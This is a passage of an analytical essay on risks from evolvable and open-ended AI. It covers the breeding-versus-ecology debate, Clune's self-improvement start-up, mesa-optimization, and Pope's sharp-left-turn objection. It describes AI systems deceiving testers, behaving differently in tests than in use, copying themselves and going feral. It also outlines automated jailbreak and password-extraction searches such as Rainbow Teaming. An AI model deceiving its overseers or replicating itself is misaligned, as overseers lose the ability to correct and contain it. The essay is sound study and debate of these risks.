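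Boudry's other example is chess. For decades, programmers have been selecting chess programs for strength, and the programs now play far better than any grandmaster without having become harder to control. He concludes that cognitive ability doesn't automatically bring a desire for self-preservation or dominance. Someone has to program that desire in, or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

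This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence by itself creates a will to power. It is less relevant to the gap that worries the biologists, which concerns what AI systems can do. A chess program can only choose moves, and however strong it becomes, no move will mislead the person testing it or copy the program to another computer. A general agent that writes software and talks to people has both kinds of action available.

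Boudry's earlier paper with Friederich also gives a reason to doubt the comparison. They describe a chess program's goal as "conditional, myopic, circumscribed, and non-reflective", and note that the program has no information about what it is or how it was trained. They say developers will have strong incentives to build systems that do understand their own situation, because such systems will be more powerful. A better comparison would be a series of increasingly capable general agents that all had the opportunity to deceive their testers. If the later agents did so no more often than the earlier ones, and testers could be confident of catching them when they did, that would support Boudry much better than chess does.

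### Many breeders, or an ecology?

So far the breeder has been a single developer with a single set of criteria. But when a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify the model, and hobbyists, businesses and criminals all select for different things. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company might select for docility, but a social media platform might then select for engagement and a spammer for getting past filters.

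Boudry replies that having many breeders is normal. Medieval crops and the older breeds of dog came from the often unconscious decisions of thousands of farmers and owners, without a central authority. He adds that people who want different things will pull AI in different directions, making it less likely that one selfish type will take over. If a company breeds an AI to be addictive, he would blame the company, as he would blame a tobacco company for its cigarettes.

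If the test is who controls reproduction, Boudry has the better of this. As long as a person decides to make each copy, the process is breeding, even when the person is a criminal. But the Price equation suggests a limit to his point about diversity. Suppose an AI's total fitness is the sum of what it gets from each group of selectors, f = f₁ + f₂ + f₃ and so on. Then the covariance with any trait is also a sum:

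Cov(f, z) = Cov(f₁, z) + Cov(f₂, z) + Cov(f₃, z) + …

Selection pressures from different groups partly cancel when some like a trait and others dislike it, as with bluntness, but they add up when nearly everyone rewards the trait. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful to the user as one candidate for such a widely rewarded trait. Businesses, hobbyists and criminals might want very different things from an agent, but all of them would tend to keep one that seemed to be doing a good job.

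Having many selectors also makes mistakes harder to undo. A medieval farmer could kill a vicious dog, but a company can't recall a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition can produce results no competitor intended. So the process may count as breeding but lack much of what makes breeding reassuring, which is having somebody who can see that a line has gone wrong and end it.

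### Judging a system by its behaviour

In *Reply to Boudry*, published in PNAS on 2 July 2026, the biologists Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeding can go wrong even under full human control, because people will only be able to evaluate complex AI "phenotypically", by how it behaves and not by how it works inside. Behavioural tests can easily miss rare, catastrophic failures. Müller and colleagues add that a trade-off between a system's usefulness and its controllability makes the problem worse.

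A system that fails once in every 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing all of 10,000 independent tests. If people then used it a million times a day, it would fail about ten times a day. That might be acceptable if a failure meant a wrong answer, but not if it meant a disaster. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, and a system that could tell the two apart might fail more often in use than in tests.

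In *What Does AI Want?*, his response to the biologists' reply, Boudry says the point is probably true and "not without risk", but not new. Dog breeders knew nothing about genes or embryos and judged their animals only by what they could see. He and Friederich had already described a case where such breeding went wrong and potatoes turned poisonous because a dormant gene became active again.

The history of breeding dogs and potatoes shows that people can domesticate something without understanding it, but it doesn't answer the worry about rare failures. A misjudged dog might bite its breeder, and a poisonous potato would harm the people who ate it, but everyone would then know to avoid that line. Breeding by trial and error works because people survive the errors. Its history can't show whether they would survive the worst errors of a very capable AI, which is part of what the two sides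 disagree about.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as deception. Boudry argues that a language model that produces a lie is continuing a story in the style of the human texts it learned from, and has no interest at stake. A moth with deceptive markings has no intentions either, but its genes spread if the deception works, whereas a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it fools anybody. Companies retrain models they catch deceiving people, so he thinks selection currently works against deception. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, and that the system could use this leverage to gain the ability to replicate. For safety, the origin of the deception matters less than whether developers detect it, because retraining removes the deception they find and could favour whatever they miss.

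### How near the danger is

Both sides accept that AI systems replicating and competing without human control would be dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and thinks it plausible that some will eventually get loose, by accident or because somebody releases them. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the biologists accept that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely. The two sides mainly disagree about how close AI has come to escaping that control.

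In their April paper, the biologists asked whether a "Wuhan moment" might be approaching. Boudry thought the comparison overblown, because the ancestors of the COVID-19 virus had been through hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, while people have controlled the evolution of AI from the start. Müller and colleagues reply that they meant that stricter regulation could have limited the known routes to a pandemic. On timing, they point to experiments in which AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting, though they say this ability did not evolve. They also cite the agreement between their own "intuition" and that of Hendrycks, even though the subtitle of their reply says the threat is too grave to be left to intuition.

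The biologists base their case for acting now on the precautionary principle, not on a forecast. They say that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. For example, Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. But he allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may be an exception.

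Boudry also expects less harm than the biologists do if AI goes feral. Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could replace humans or at least dominate them. Boudry expects something more like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In a footnote he mentions an awkward exception, that early humans drove many large animals to extinction, but he thinks feral AI would face much more capable opposition than mammoths did. His argument depends on the obedient systems being at least roughly as capable as the feral ones and staying obedient.

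*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a letter that PNAS published eight days after the biologists' reply, offers a way to make the question of timing more precise. It proposes checking five properties of any system of agents: whether it can create new instances of itself; whether changes to its code, memory or instructions persist from one version to the next; how new variants arise; what selects among them; and what access it has to the outside world. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has heritable code, a source of variation and a selection pressure. By Boudry's account, none of its agents reproduces autonomously in the wild. If developers let such agents copy themselves and gave them access to outside computers, Boudry would have much less reason to call the danger distant.

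## The view that the work should go ahead

Clune accepts much of the case against his own programme but is going ahead with the work. In his 2026 statement, he describes losing sleep over the decision and gives three reasons for it. He expects the benefits of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to outweigh the risks, he thinks somebody will build self-improving AI whatever he does, and he believes open-ended search can make AI development safer. He also has money at stake. According to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026), investors valued his company, Recursive Superintelligence, at $4.65 billion before it had released a product. That doesn't make his arguments wrong, but it is a reason to assess each one separately rather than rely on his overall judgement.

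### Benefits and speed

Clune hopes superintelligence could cure all diseases, provide abundance without further damage to ecosystems, and give everyone a nearly free personal education. He expects massive disruption along the way and says society would have to rethink how it shares resources so that the least well-off gain too. He doesn't estimate the size of the risk.

Any superintelligence that did what people wanted would bring these benefits, however it was made. So they are a reason to prefer open-ended search to the manual path, which Clune considered safer, only if the search reaches superintelligence sooner or the manual path fails. Recursive called open-ended self-improvement the "fastest path to superintelligence" in its launch announcement, according to The Decoder.

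The trade-off is then between time gained and risk added. Suppose the faster route brings the benefits forward by d years, each worth b, and raises the chance of a catastrophe by r, where the catastrophe would cost L. Taking the faster route is worthwhile only if

d × b > r × L

If a catastrophe would be as bad as losing a thousand years of the benefits, one extra percentage point of risk cancels out the gain from getting them ten years sooner. People who think the loss would be smaller, or that waiting is also dangerous, will get a different answer. Clune compares the technology's total benefits with its total risks, which doesn't settle whether getting the benefits sooner is worth the extra risk.

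Clune's case in 2019 was more tentative, and he was defending only a paper that told people about a possibly faster and more dangerous path. He believed that technology does more good than harm, but added that this one could be an exception. He thought society was better off knowing about the path than leaving that knowledge to a few experts, although very intelligent people had told him they disagreed. He also found it hard to imagine society not pursuing the path if it proved to be the fastest.

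By 2026, the caveat about an exception no longer appears, and "if it is inevitable" has become a belief that it is. The argument about an informed public no longer appears either, which makes sense because it is a reason to write about a technology, not to found a company that builds it. The claim that open-ended search can serve as a safety tool is new.

### Would somebody build it anyway?

Many others could do the work. *Don't Be Afraid of Self-Improving AI, Says a16z-Backed Startup Mirendil* (Wright, 2026) describes another start-up in the field, which its investors value at $1 billion, and the largest AI companies already use their models to speed up their own research. In 2019 Clune also appealed to history, saying he struggled to think of a powerful technology that humanity had not invented soon after it could. Human reproductive cloning may be an exception. After scientists cloned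 a sheep in 1996, many countries banned the cloning of people, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. But a cloned child offers no great commercial or military advantage, while self-improving AI might offer both, so the example shows only that restraint is possible when the temptation is fairly weak.

"Inevitable" could also mean "soon" or "eventually". In 2019 Clune complained that very few scientists were working on AI-GAs and urged society to invest substantially more. He argued that even a 1% to 5% chance of this path reaching general AI first justified a corresponding share of resources. That advice would have had little point if money and researchers didn't affect when AI-GAs arrived. He can consistently hold that they will arrive eventually, but then a well-funded new company may make them arrive sooner, leaving less time for safety research. The argument for joining in works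 only if the careful company's improvement to the outcome outweighs the harm of hastening it. Clune promises that Recursive will prioritise safety and do more safety work as the technology becomes more powerful, but he doesn't name a result that would make the company stop.

Critics answer that if the problem is what competitors will do, the solution is to restrain those competitors. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, calls on Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors) and to push for binding laws that would make its rivals stop too. Aguirre was not writing about Recursive, but his reply also applies to Clune's argument, because someone who builds a dangerous technology only because others will has good reason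 to support a law that stops everyone.

Many people asked for such limits in 2026. AI Safety Connect and two other organisations issued the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urged countries to limit recursive self-improvement while their representatives were at the UN General Assembly in September. Four days later, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, called for immediate limits in response to a joint statement by heads of state. Signatories of *Say No To Reckless AI* oppose any AI system designed to improve itself autonomously. They also want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Concern extends well beyond AI researchers. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include a teachers' union, an actors' union and a congress of Christian leaders.

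These calls show that many people want to stop self-improving AI, but they don't show that it can be stopped. A ban would need to define what it prohibits, and Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that the leading companies don't agree on a definition. Some count any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others mean only a fully autonomous process. In the article, the computer scientist John Thickstun points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. A ban under the broader definition would therefore prohibit ordinary practice. Full autonomy, which Aguirre calls "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", had not been achieved when the article appeared in September. A ban on it could still come in time if somebody could define where supervised research ends.

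Clune's claim that the work is inevitable may be weaker for open-ended search than for AI in general. Clune named the AI-GA path's need for computing power as a major drawback, and in July 2026 Recursive signed a $410 million agreement to run its research system on Amazon's cloud, according to Amazon (2026). Governments can find and regulate data centres much more easily than ideas. If better algorithms made the same search possible on a few ordinary machines, Clune's claim would be much harder to dispute.

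### Open-ended search as a safety tool

Clune argues that open-ended search can make AI safer, and he cites three systems that he or others at Recursive helped create. All three search for weaknesses or unexpected abilities in language models.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that searches for prompts that lead a chat model to give unsafe answers. The program keeps a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten styles of manipulation, and tries to fill each cell with the most effective prompt it can find. At each step, one language model rewrites an existing prompt to suit a different cell, the target model answers it, and a third model judges whether it worked better than the prompt already in that cell. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts worked against the two Llama models in the main experiment, and 98% against two others. A version that ignored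 its earlier finds did worse, so the search improved on what the language model could produce alone.

The researchers then used 1,200 such prompts to train one of the Llama models to refuse. On 300 held-back prompts, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 92% to 0.3%, with hardly any loss on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, it ended with a success rate of 39%. The new search could adapt to the retraining, while the held-back prompts came from searches against the old model. The 39% is therefore a better guide to how the model would fare against a persistent attacker, and it is still a large improvement. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds to lower the success rate.

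People chose the grid's categories, so Rainbow Teaming searches only for kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, let a language model choose what to test. The model invents a task, writes code to score it, and gives it to the model under study unless it too closely resembles earlier ones. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both models, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at a cost of about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved one task, a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but failed another that required three simple changes to a sentence.

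Human raters considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly matched the raters' scores (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Where the two differed, the automatic scoring tended to pass answers that people would have failed. It was also less reliable on very difficult tasks, which is a problem for safety testing because the abilities that worry people most are likely to be the hardest to score.

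The list of tasks was also far from complete, as about a fifth of the proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. When Lu and colleagues gave the scientist's role to Claude Sonnet 3.5, it came up with 2,873 new tasks for the same GPT-4o, some in areas that GPT-4o had not explored. The results evidently depend a good deal on which model does the searching. Lu and colleagues recommend such searches as an addition to existing safety tests, not a replacement.

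The third system also tries to repair what it finds. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), language models write programs for two opposing sides, and each side improves by competing with the other. In a simple safety game, attacking programs try to extract a secret password from a chatbot and defending programs try to protect it. Three versions of the search each found attacks that beat the first six of seven ready-made defences, but none beat the seventh, which combined several of the others. A control version that got no feedback on its results failed completely from the fifth defence onwards.

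The search then wrote new defences, which also had to let the chatbot answer harmless questions. Within ten rounds it had defences that stopped all 18 of the strong attacks that Dharna and colleagues used as a test. The control version did too, so defence seems to be easier than attack in this game. Dharna and colleagues think an automated system would probably close holes as soon as it discovered them. But those 18 attacks came from searches against the old defences, and a fresh search might find holes in the new ones, just as a fresh Rainbow Teaming search found remaining weaknesses in the retrained Llama model.

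So open-ended search is useful for finding failures, and sometimes for fixing them, but that is far from making an open-ended process safe. In these experiments the model under test did not change during the search, and a judge could usually recognise a failure in a single answer. An AI-GA would keep producing new agents, possibly with unfamiliar architectures, and the failures that matter might show up only over months of behaviour. To support the larger claim, researchers could run a tester alongside a search that produces increasingly capable agents, remove or repair whatever it caught, and then bring in a different tester that had played no part in the run. The claim would have real support if the second tester found fewer and fewer failures as the agents grew more capable.

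The examples also don't depend on anybody building an AI-GA. The models these systems tested came from hand-designed pipelines, and a developer could use all three systems without trying to create general AI through open-ended search. The examples are therefore a weak reason to pursue Clune's programme, though a good one to fund this kind of testing.

### Could divergence be a good thing?

Ecoffet and colleagues make a less familiar argument for open-ended search. They suggest that it may be desirable for the agents to depart from the explicit incentive, although AI safety researchers usually treat such goal divergence as a fault. They give humanity as an example.

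Reasoning first spread, on their account, because it served survival and reproduction. People then turned it on their own desires, asked which ones deserved to be followed, and built cultures and institutions with other aims. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that a society which ruthlessly maximised reproduction would have got rid of creativity, justice, love and much else as inefficient. They conclude that nearly everything of moral worth comes from humans having gone beyond the search's explicit incentive. (Love may be a doubtful example, since parents who love their children tend to raise more of them.)

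The argument is strongest for a search that rewards only survival and copying. An agent that adopted this incentive as its own goal would care only about surviving and copying itself. That is close to the worst result its makers could get, so they would have to hope that the agent's goals differed from what the search rewarded.

They would also have to hope that it went in the right direction. The standard example of a disastrous goal in AI safety is turning everything within reach into paperclips. If a search that rewarded survival happened to produce an agent with that goal, the agent would have gone beyond its explicit incentive just as humans did. The makers want the agent's goals to be close to their ideal objective, and moving away from the explicit incentive can take those goals further from it as easily as closer.

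People are also poorly placed to judge the human case, because they judge it by the values that the divergence produced. If somebody had run evolution on Earth to get as many copies of certain genes as possible, they would see contraception as a serious malfunction, and it would be little comfort to them that it had made humans' lives better. Human freedom has also been bad for other species; Clune himself writes that people are causing mass extinction. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine that evolution was aiming at *beneficial* intelligence, which leaves open whom it should benefit. Someone running an AI-GA would be outside the agents' society, and could not assume that what was good for the agents would be good for people.

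Ecoffet and colleagues accept that intelligent agents may not become good by themselves. They grant that there is fairly strong philosophical support for the orthogonality thesis, the view that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any goal. A superintelligent paperclip-maker, for example, might understand that its goal was trivial and still pursue it.

They do, however, mention moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, agents from very different simulated worlds might still reason their way to the same moral truths, much as they might all discover the same theorems, and humans could hope to agree with them on those truths. Ecoffet and colleagues say only that realism, which philosophers dispute, would make this kind of agreement more likely.

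Even if moral realism is true, that alone would not make the agents safe. They would have to discover the moral truths and also care about them. The orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect that they would care. The truths would also have to be acceptable to people. For example, an agent might conclude, correctly, that a billion simulated minds mattered more than the laboratory that made them. If realism is false, agents and people have no common set of moral truths to find through reflection, so any agreement between them would have to come from something they already share, such as similar evolutionary pressures.

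## Does humanity's departure from genetic fitness predict what evolved agents will want?

Human evolution is the usual illustration of goal divergence, but some people also treat it as evidence that AI systems will diverge in a similar way. The argument has three premises:

1. Evolution selected humans only for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans mostly pursue other things, and often give up fitness to get them.
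3. A search that selects AI agents for some result X resembles evolution in the ways that matter.

If all three hold, the search will probably produce agents that pursue something other than X.

The human case shows only that evolved agents can depart from the objective they were selected for. It is much weaker evidence that they will usually depart so far that their makers would hardly recognise that objective in what the agents want. Evolution has produced a great many species with brains, and only humans have departed from fitness so conspicuously.

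### Was fitness ever the target?

One objection is that evolution never selected for fitness itself. It favours long fur in a cold climate and short fur in a warm one. In some conditions it favours bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote, and in others bacteria that make neither. This differs from a trainer rewarding the same achievement every time. On this view, fitness measures how strongly selection acts, not what it selects for. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) gives some support for this. It compares four major definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each of them fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. It adds that biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

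If so, modern humans look less like a failure of training. They still want food, sex, company and children, all of which selection favoured, and they had no single goal to abandon. AI developers, however, can reward one explicit goal from the start, so they might expect better results than evolution produced.

Defenders of the analogy reply that the traits selection favours have something in common. Dark moths spread where being dark helps moths survive and reproduce, so it seems reasonable to say that selection favours survival and reproduction overall. The behaviour that earns a reward also changes in ordinary machine learning. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself may win with some tactic early on and lose with it later, once its opponents can counter it. Old drives can also lead to very new behaviour. Evolution did not select anybody for eradicating smallpox,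 but curiosity, fear of death and concern for others led people to do it once they understood the disease. Such drives can be satisfied in many ways, so an intelligent agent may find some that selection never tested.

Whichever side is right about moths, the objection offers little reassurance about AI-GAs, because an open-ended search doesn't reward one explicit goal from the start. It keeps generating new environments with their own measures of success, so its agents would face a long series of local pressures, much as animals did. If shifting pressures explain why people don't care about genetic fitness, they are also a reason to expect that an AI-GA's agents won't care about its explicit incentive.

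Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts that evolution optimises for something like the number of copies of a species' genes, but denies that humans have failed by that measure, scoring them more than 10,000 times higher than a typical species of great ape. Cannell argues that if intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, there should be remains of clever species that died out soon after developing technology, and nobody has found any. Cannell regards contraception as a minor flaw in a design that has worked extremely well, but concedes that only the descendants of survivors can ask the question. Human success is therefore poor evidence of how often such designs work, though the absence of failed predecessors is somewhat better evidence.

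Commenters replied that selection increases a gene's share of the population, not the total number of copies. Suppose gene A gives its carriers slightly more offspring, but every copy slightly reduces everyone's number of offspring. The gene will spread to the whole species even if this drives it to extinction. A gene with the opposite effects will disappear, although it would have made the species more numerous. By this standard, people who could raise more children and choose not to are acting against what selection favours, however many humans there are. Cannell answered that humans are not a failure on any reasonable measure, and that selection between groups holds genes like A in check. The commenters also disagreed about birth rates. One put the world's fertility rate at 2.3 children per woman, just above the 2.1 or so that keeps a population stable, but many rich countries were already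 below that level.

Human success is less reassuring for somebody running an AI-GA than Cannell suggests, because Cannell's argument is about whether a search produces what it selects for. That matters to the person running the search only if they selected for what they wanted.

### Why a search might favour proxies

There are also theoretical reasons to expect divergence, which don't depend on how the human case turned out. Hubinger and colleagues describe an outer search that produces an optimizer as follows:

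θ* = arg max_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the agent's parameters and π_θ is its policy, meaning how it acts in each situation. The agent picks the policy that scores highest on its own objective, O_mesa. The outer search then picks the parameters whose policy scores highest on the base objective, O_base. The search never compares the two objectives, so any O_mesa that leads to high-scoring behaviour can be selected.

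Many objectives will often produce the same behavior in training, as in the mazes where every door was red. Extra information in the training worlds may not help to separate them. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the search rewards light from the lamp. The delay before each reward is evidence that the reward comes from the light rather than the button press. But an agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons still behave identically, and the search selects agents only by their behavior.

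Proxies also save the agent work, as hunger saves an animal from calculating how a meal will affect its descendants. Hubinger and colleagues expect more pressure towards proxies in complex environments, where there is more to calculate and there are more proxies to choose from. An open-ended search is meant to make its environments more complex.

A proxy may also be simpler to build in. Early humans couldn't see or hear anything that revealed DNA to them, so evolution could have made them care about their genes only by giving them an innate model of genetics. Food and pain are much easier to specify. Evolution had to specify the brain through DNA, a narrow channel that Hubinger and colleagues call an information funnel, which favoured short descriptions. Deep learning usually has no such funnel, because it sets each weight directly. But one might appear in a meta-learning system that designs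 architectures, as an AI-GA does, because the system has to learn one way of creating them that works for every problem.

Finally, a search that improves agents in small steps will probably produce agents that pursue proxies before ones that pursue the base objective. An agent benefits from learning how its actions affect food before it benefits from learning how food affects the number of its descendants. With further training, it may come to pursue the base objective, or it may keep pursuing the proxy.

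These arguments are informal, and they are better evidence of how often proxies will arise than of how much harm they will do. A proxy is harmless if it keeps tracking the objective in every environment the agent encounters. People therefore return to the human case, in which the proxies visibly diverged from the objective.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) disputes the premise that training an AI resembles evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted point at which an AI's abilities suddenly improve in many fields at once and the methods that had kept it aligned stop working. People who expect one often point to humans, who built a technological civilisation very quickly by evolutionary standards.

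Pope has a specific explanation for the human leap. When most animals die, what they have learned is lost, and only their genes carry anything forward. Humans pass on part of what they learn through culture. Suppose that a brain makes two updates a second, which Pope considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. The number of updates per generation is then

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion

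Evolution makes one update per generation. If culture preserves only 1 part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, it still retains the equivalent of about 120,000 brain updates, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion can hold even if they are far off. If culture preserved only 1 part in a million, it would still advance about 1,000 times faster.

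On this account, culture began to preserve what brains learned, nearly all of which had previously been lost. Brains did not suddenly become much better at learning. Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable gain available, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than spreading it over millions of small ones and deleting each after a single outer step. They do train each new model from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than its predecessor that reusing the old work would gain them relatively little.

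Pope argues separately that the difference between ancestral and modern humans' desires is weak evidence about what a trained AI will do in an unfamiliar situation. Pope's reason is that brains learn throughout life, so a modern person is a new training run on new data, and it is unsurprising that runs on different data produce different desires. The usual analogy instead treats humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and that now lives in another, like an AI that developers train in a laboratory and then release.

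To get a sharp left turn for the same reasons that humans did, Pope says, an AI developer would have to do three things:

1. deliberately create an inner optimizer whose own loss function (the measure it learns to reduce) does not mention human values;
2. give this inner optimizer billions of times more optimization power than the outer one;
3. let it run without any supervision, limits or intervention from the outer one.

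Pope compares this to building a car with landmines for hubcaps.

### Replies to Pope

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thinks these conditions are stricter than necessary. An inner optimizer that arises by accident is no safer than one created on purpose. It need not be billions of times stronger than the outer optimizer, only better at whatever matters. The outer process can also supervise it and still fail to control it. Genetic fitness does constrain culture, for example by limiting the growth of celibate religious communities, but it has not made culture serve fitness. These objections seem right about misalignment in general, but Pope's list covers only what would repeat the human leap by the same mechanism.

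Mowshowitz also objects to the claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. Imagine that civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, at a steady pace, and that people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. Anyone who learned this would surely become less worried about AI, so what really happened should make them more worried. The disagreement is easier to see as a ratio. Let E be the human leap and G a general tendency for inner learners to leap ahead and diverge. The strength of the evidence for G is

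P(E | G) / P(E | not G)

If Pope's explanation is right, the leap was almost certain with or without a general tendency, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the leap is almost no evidence for such a tendency. Mowshowitz must think the leap's probability without a general tendency is well below 1.

Another reply to Pope argues that nobody understands what happened to humans well enough to settle this. Animals pass on more than genes, since many teach their young or let them imitate, and beavers leave their dams behind. In some areas of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. This suggests a large capacity for copying, though scientists dispute what these neurons are for. If so much could already pass between generations, it is odd that evolution had not exploited a possible 100,000-fold gain.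 Perhaps that gain required a particular discovery, such as symbolic language, that started culture as a second evolutionary search. If so, an AI might also leap ahead after making a discovery of its own, even if its developers had wasted nothing.

Pope's explanation is still plausible, because imitation passes on far less information than speech does, and young beavers don't seem to build on their parents' techniques as people do. But the explanation is uncertain enough that the human case should count as some evidence about what evolved agents will want.

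In a later exchange in the comments on Pope's essay, one commenter suggested that very long chains of thought, the working that a language model writes out before it answers, come close to meeting the three conditions on hard problems, since the model may search for a long time before training scores the result. Another replied that training can also reward or penalise what the model writes along the way, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also begins each chain with whatever it has already learned about human values, while a newborn has to start again. The protection these differences offer may not last, because developers can choose to reward only the answer, and the same commenter expected them to move away from readable text because human language isn't the best medium for every problem. The scale also differs, since even a chain of a million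 words would be about a thousand times shorter than Pope's billion updates. Long chains of thought therefore restore part of evolution's two-level structure, whereas an AI-GA has that structure from the beginning.

### Pope's conditions applied to AI-GAs

Pope was writing about how companies train AI, and says that they don't use an outer optimizer to search over inner learning processes. Clune proposes such a search. Pope thinks a developer would have to create an inner optimizer deliberately, and creating one is the purpose of Clune's programme.

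Whether an evolved agent's loss function would include human values depends on where the agent's rewards come from. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from the same kind of reward that the outer search selects on. This is as if people felt pleasure in proportion to the spread of their genes. Evolution instead selected for genetic fitness and produced brains that learn from other rewards.

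Other systems are closer to evolution. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024), the outer loop learns to produce the reward signal itself. On variations of a task, agents trained with the learned signals succeeded more often than agents trained on detailed handwritten rewards. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a search that decides what agents should learn to predict and how they should use the predictions. If learned rewards keep beating handwritten ones, developers will have a good reason to stop writing rewards, and in a full AI-GA they would not write any. Clune suggests that the program generating the worlds could draw on the internet, including textbooks and videos of people, which might help the agents understand humans, but an agent can understand human values without being rewarded for following them.

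Pope's views on where values come from make this more worrying. Pope thinks an AI's values depend much more on its training data than on its architecture, and is more concerned about AI systems that keep refining their own training data than about those that do AI research, because the feedback could move them away from human-compatible values. An AI-GA automates the choice of training data. The point about fresh training runs has a similar implication. If an agent's desires depend on what it experiences in its own lifetime, the search in an AI-GA has a good deal of control over those desires because it selects the experiences.

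So an AI-GA largely meets the condition about the inner optimizer. The condition about optimization power is harder to meet, and Pope doubts anybody will come near it, because a system weighted so heavily toward its inner loop would be inefficient. Pope's example is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method that finds good starting weights for a learner. It used 10 to 40 times more computing power in the inner loop than in the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

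The ratio in more recent systems is also far from a billion to one. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) presented DiscoRL, a search for learning rules. *GREMLIN* (2026) follows the same procedure at a smaller scale and uses generated games, which brings it a little closer to an AI-GA. Its agents took 181.8 million game steps while learning and another 43.0 million in separate evaluation trials that the outer loop used to improve the rule, a ratio of about four to one.

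But totals like these may be the wrong comparison, because nearly all the work of evolution also consisted of animals living their lives. Pope's figure of a billion comes from evolution making corrections only once per generation, while brains were learning all the time. The relevant quantity is therefore how much an agent learns between outer updates. GREMLIN uses meta-gradients, which estimate how a change to the learning rule would affect the agent's later performance. In the version that *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes, the outer loop adjusts the agent's learned rewards using fresh experience from its most recent parameters, so it can make many corrections within a lifetime.

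An outer search that evaluated agents only at the end of their lifetimes would be much more like evolution. DiscoRL's longest lifetimes lasted 200 million steps. With lifetimes that long, such a search would make one correction every 200 million steps, about a sixth of Pope's 1.2 billion. The comparison is rough, since agents often make one update from many steps, but it shows that a plausible system could have an extreme ratio of steps to corrections.

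Developers have practical reasons to build such a system. Clune notes that meta-learning often requires calculating gradients through the whole learning process, and that limits on computing power and memory restrict how long the tasks can last. One way to avoid this is to treat the inner learner as a black box and look only at its results. The system that learned its agents' rewards treats its inner algorithm as a black box, although its learning periods lasted only 4,000 steps. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) reports a reinforcement-learning algorithm produced by an outer loop using evolution strategies, methods that need only the scores of slightly altered versions of the algorithm.

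A human-style leap would also require a search that discards what its agents learn until they find a way to pass it on. Clune imagines populations that develop language in simulated worlds and accumulate knowledge over time. If every agent there started from scratch, inventing culture might let them keep a large amount of learning that had been lost, as Pope believes it did for humans. But many searches already preserve what their agents learn. POET copies trained walkers, including their weights, to new courses, and agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine inherit code that their ancestors rewrote. In systems like these, culture would save much less learning that would otherwise be lost.

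The imbalance in resources mainly affects how sudden the change would be. Pope attributes the human leap in ability to this imbalance, but says humanity's indifference to fitness comes from the two-level structure itself, and calls that indifference "an easily predicted consequence". An AI-GA with a modest imbalance might therefore produce agents with unintended goals but no sudden leap in ability.

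The makers of an AI-GA can choose to supervise agents as they learn, and could correct them or pause the run, whereas evolution can't intervene when a young person starts to learn that they would rather not have children. How well this works may depend on the kind of search. Pope argues elsewhere that white-box optimization, which can use information about a system's internal parameters, controls systems better than black-box optimization does, even if nobody understands how the systems work. By that standard, the methods that make long lifetimes practical also give the outer search less control.

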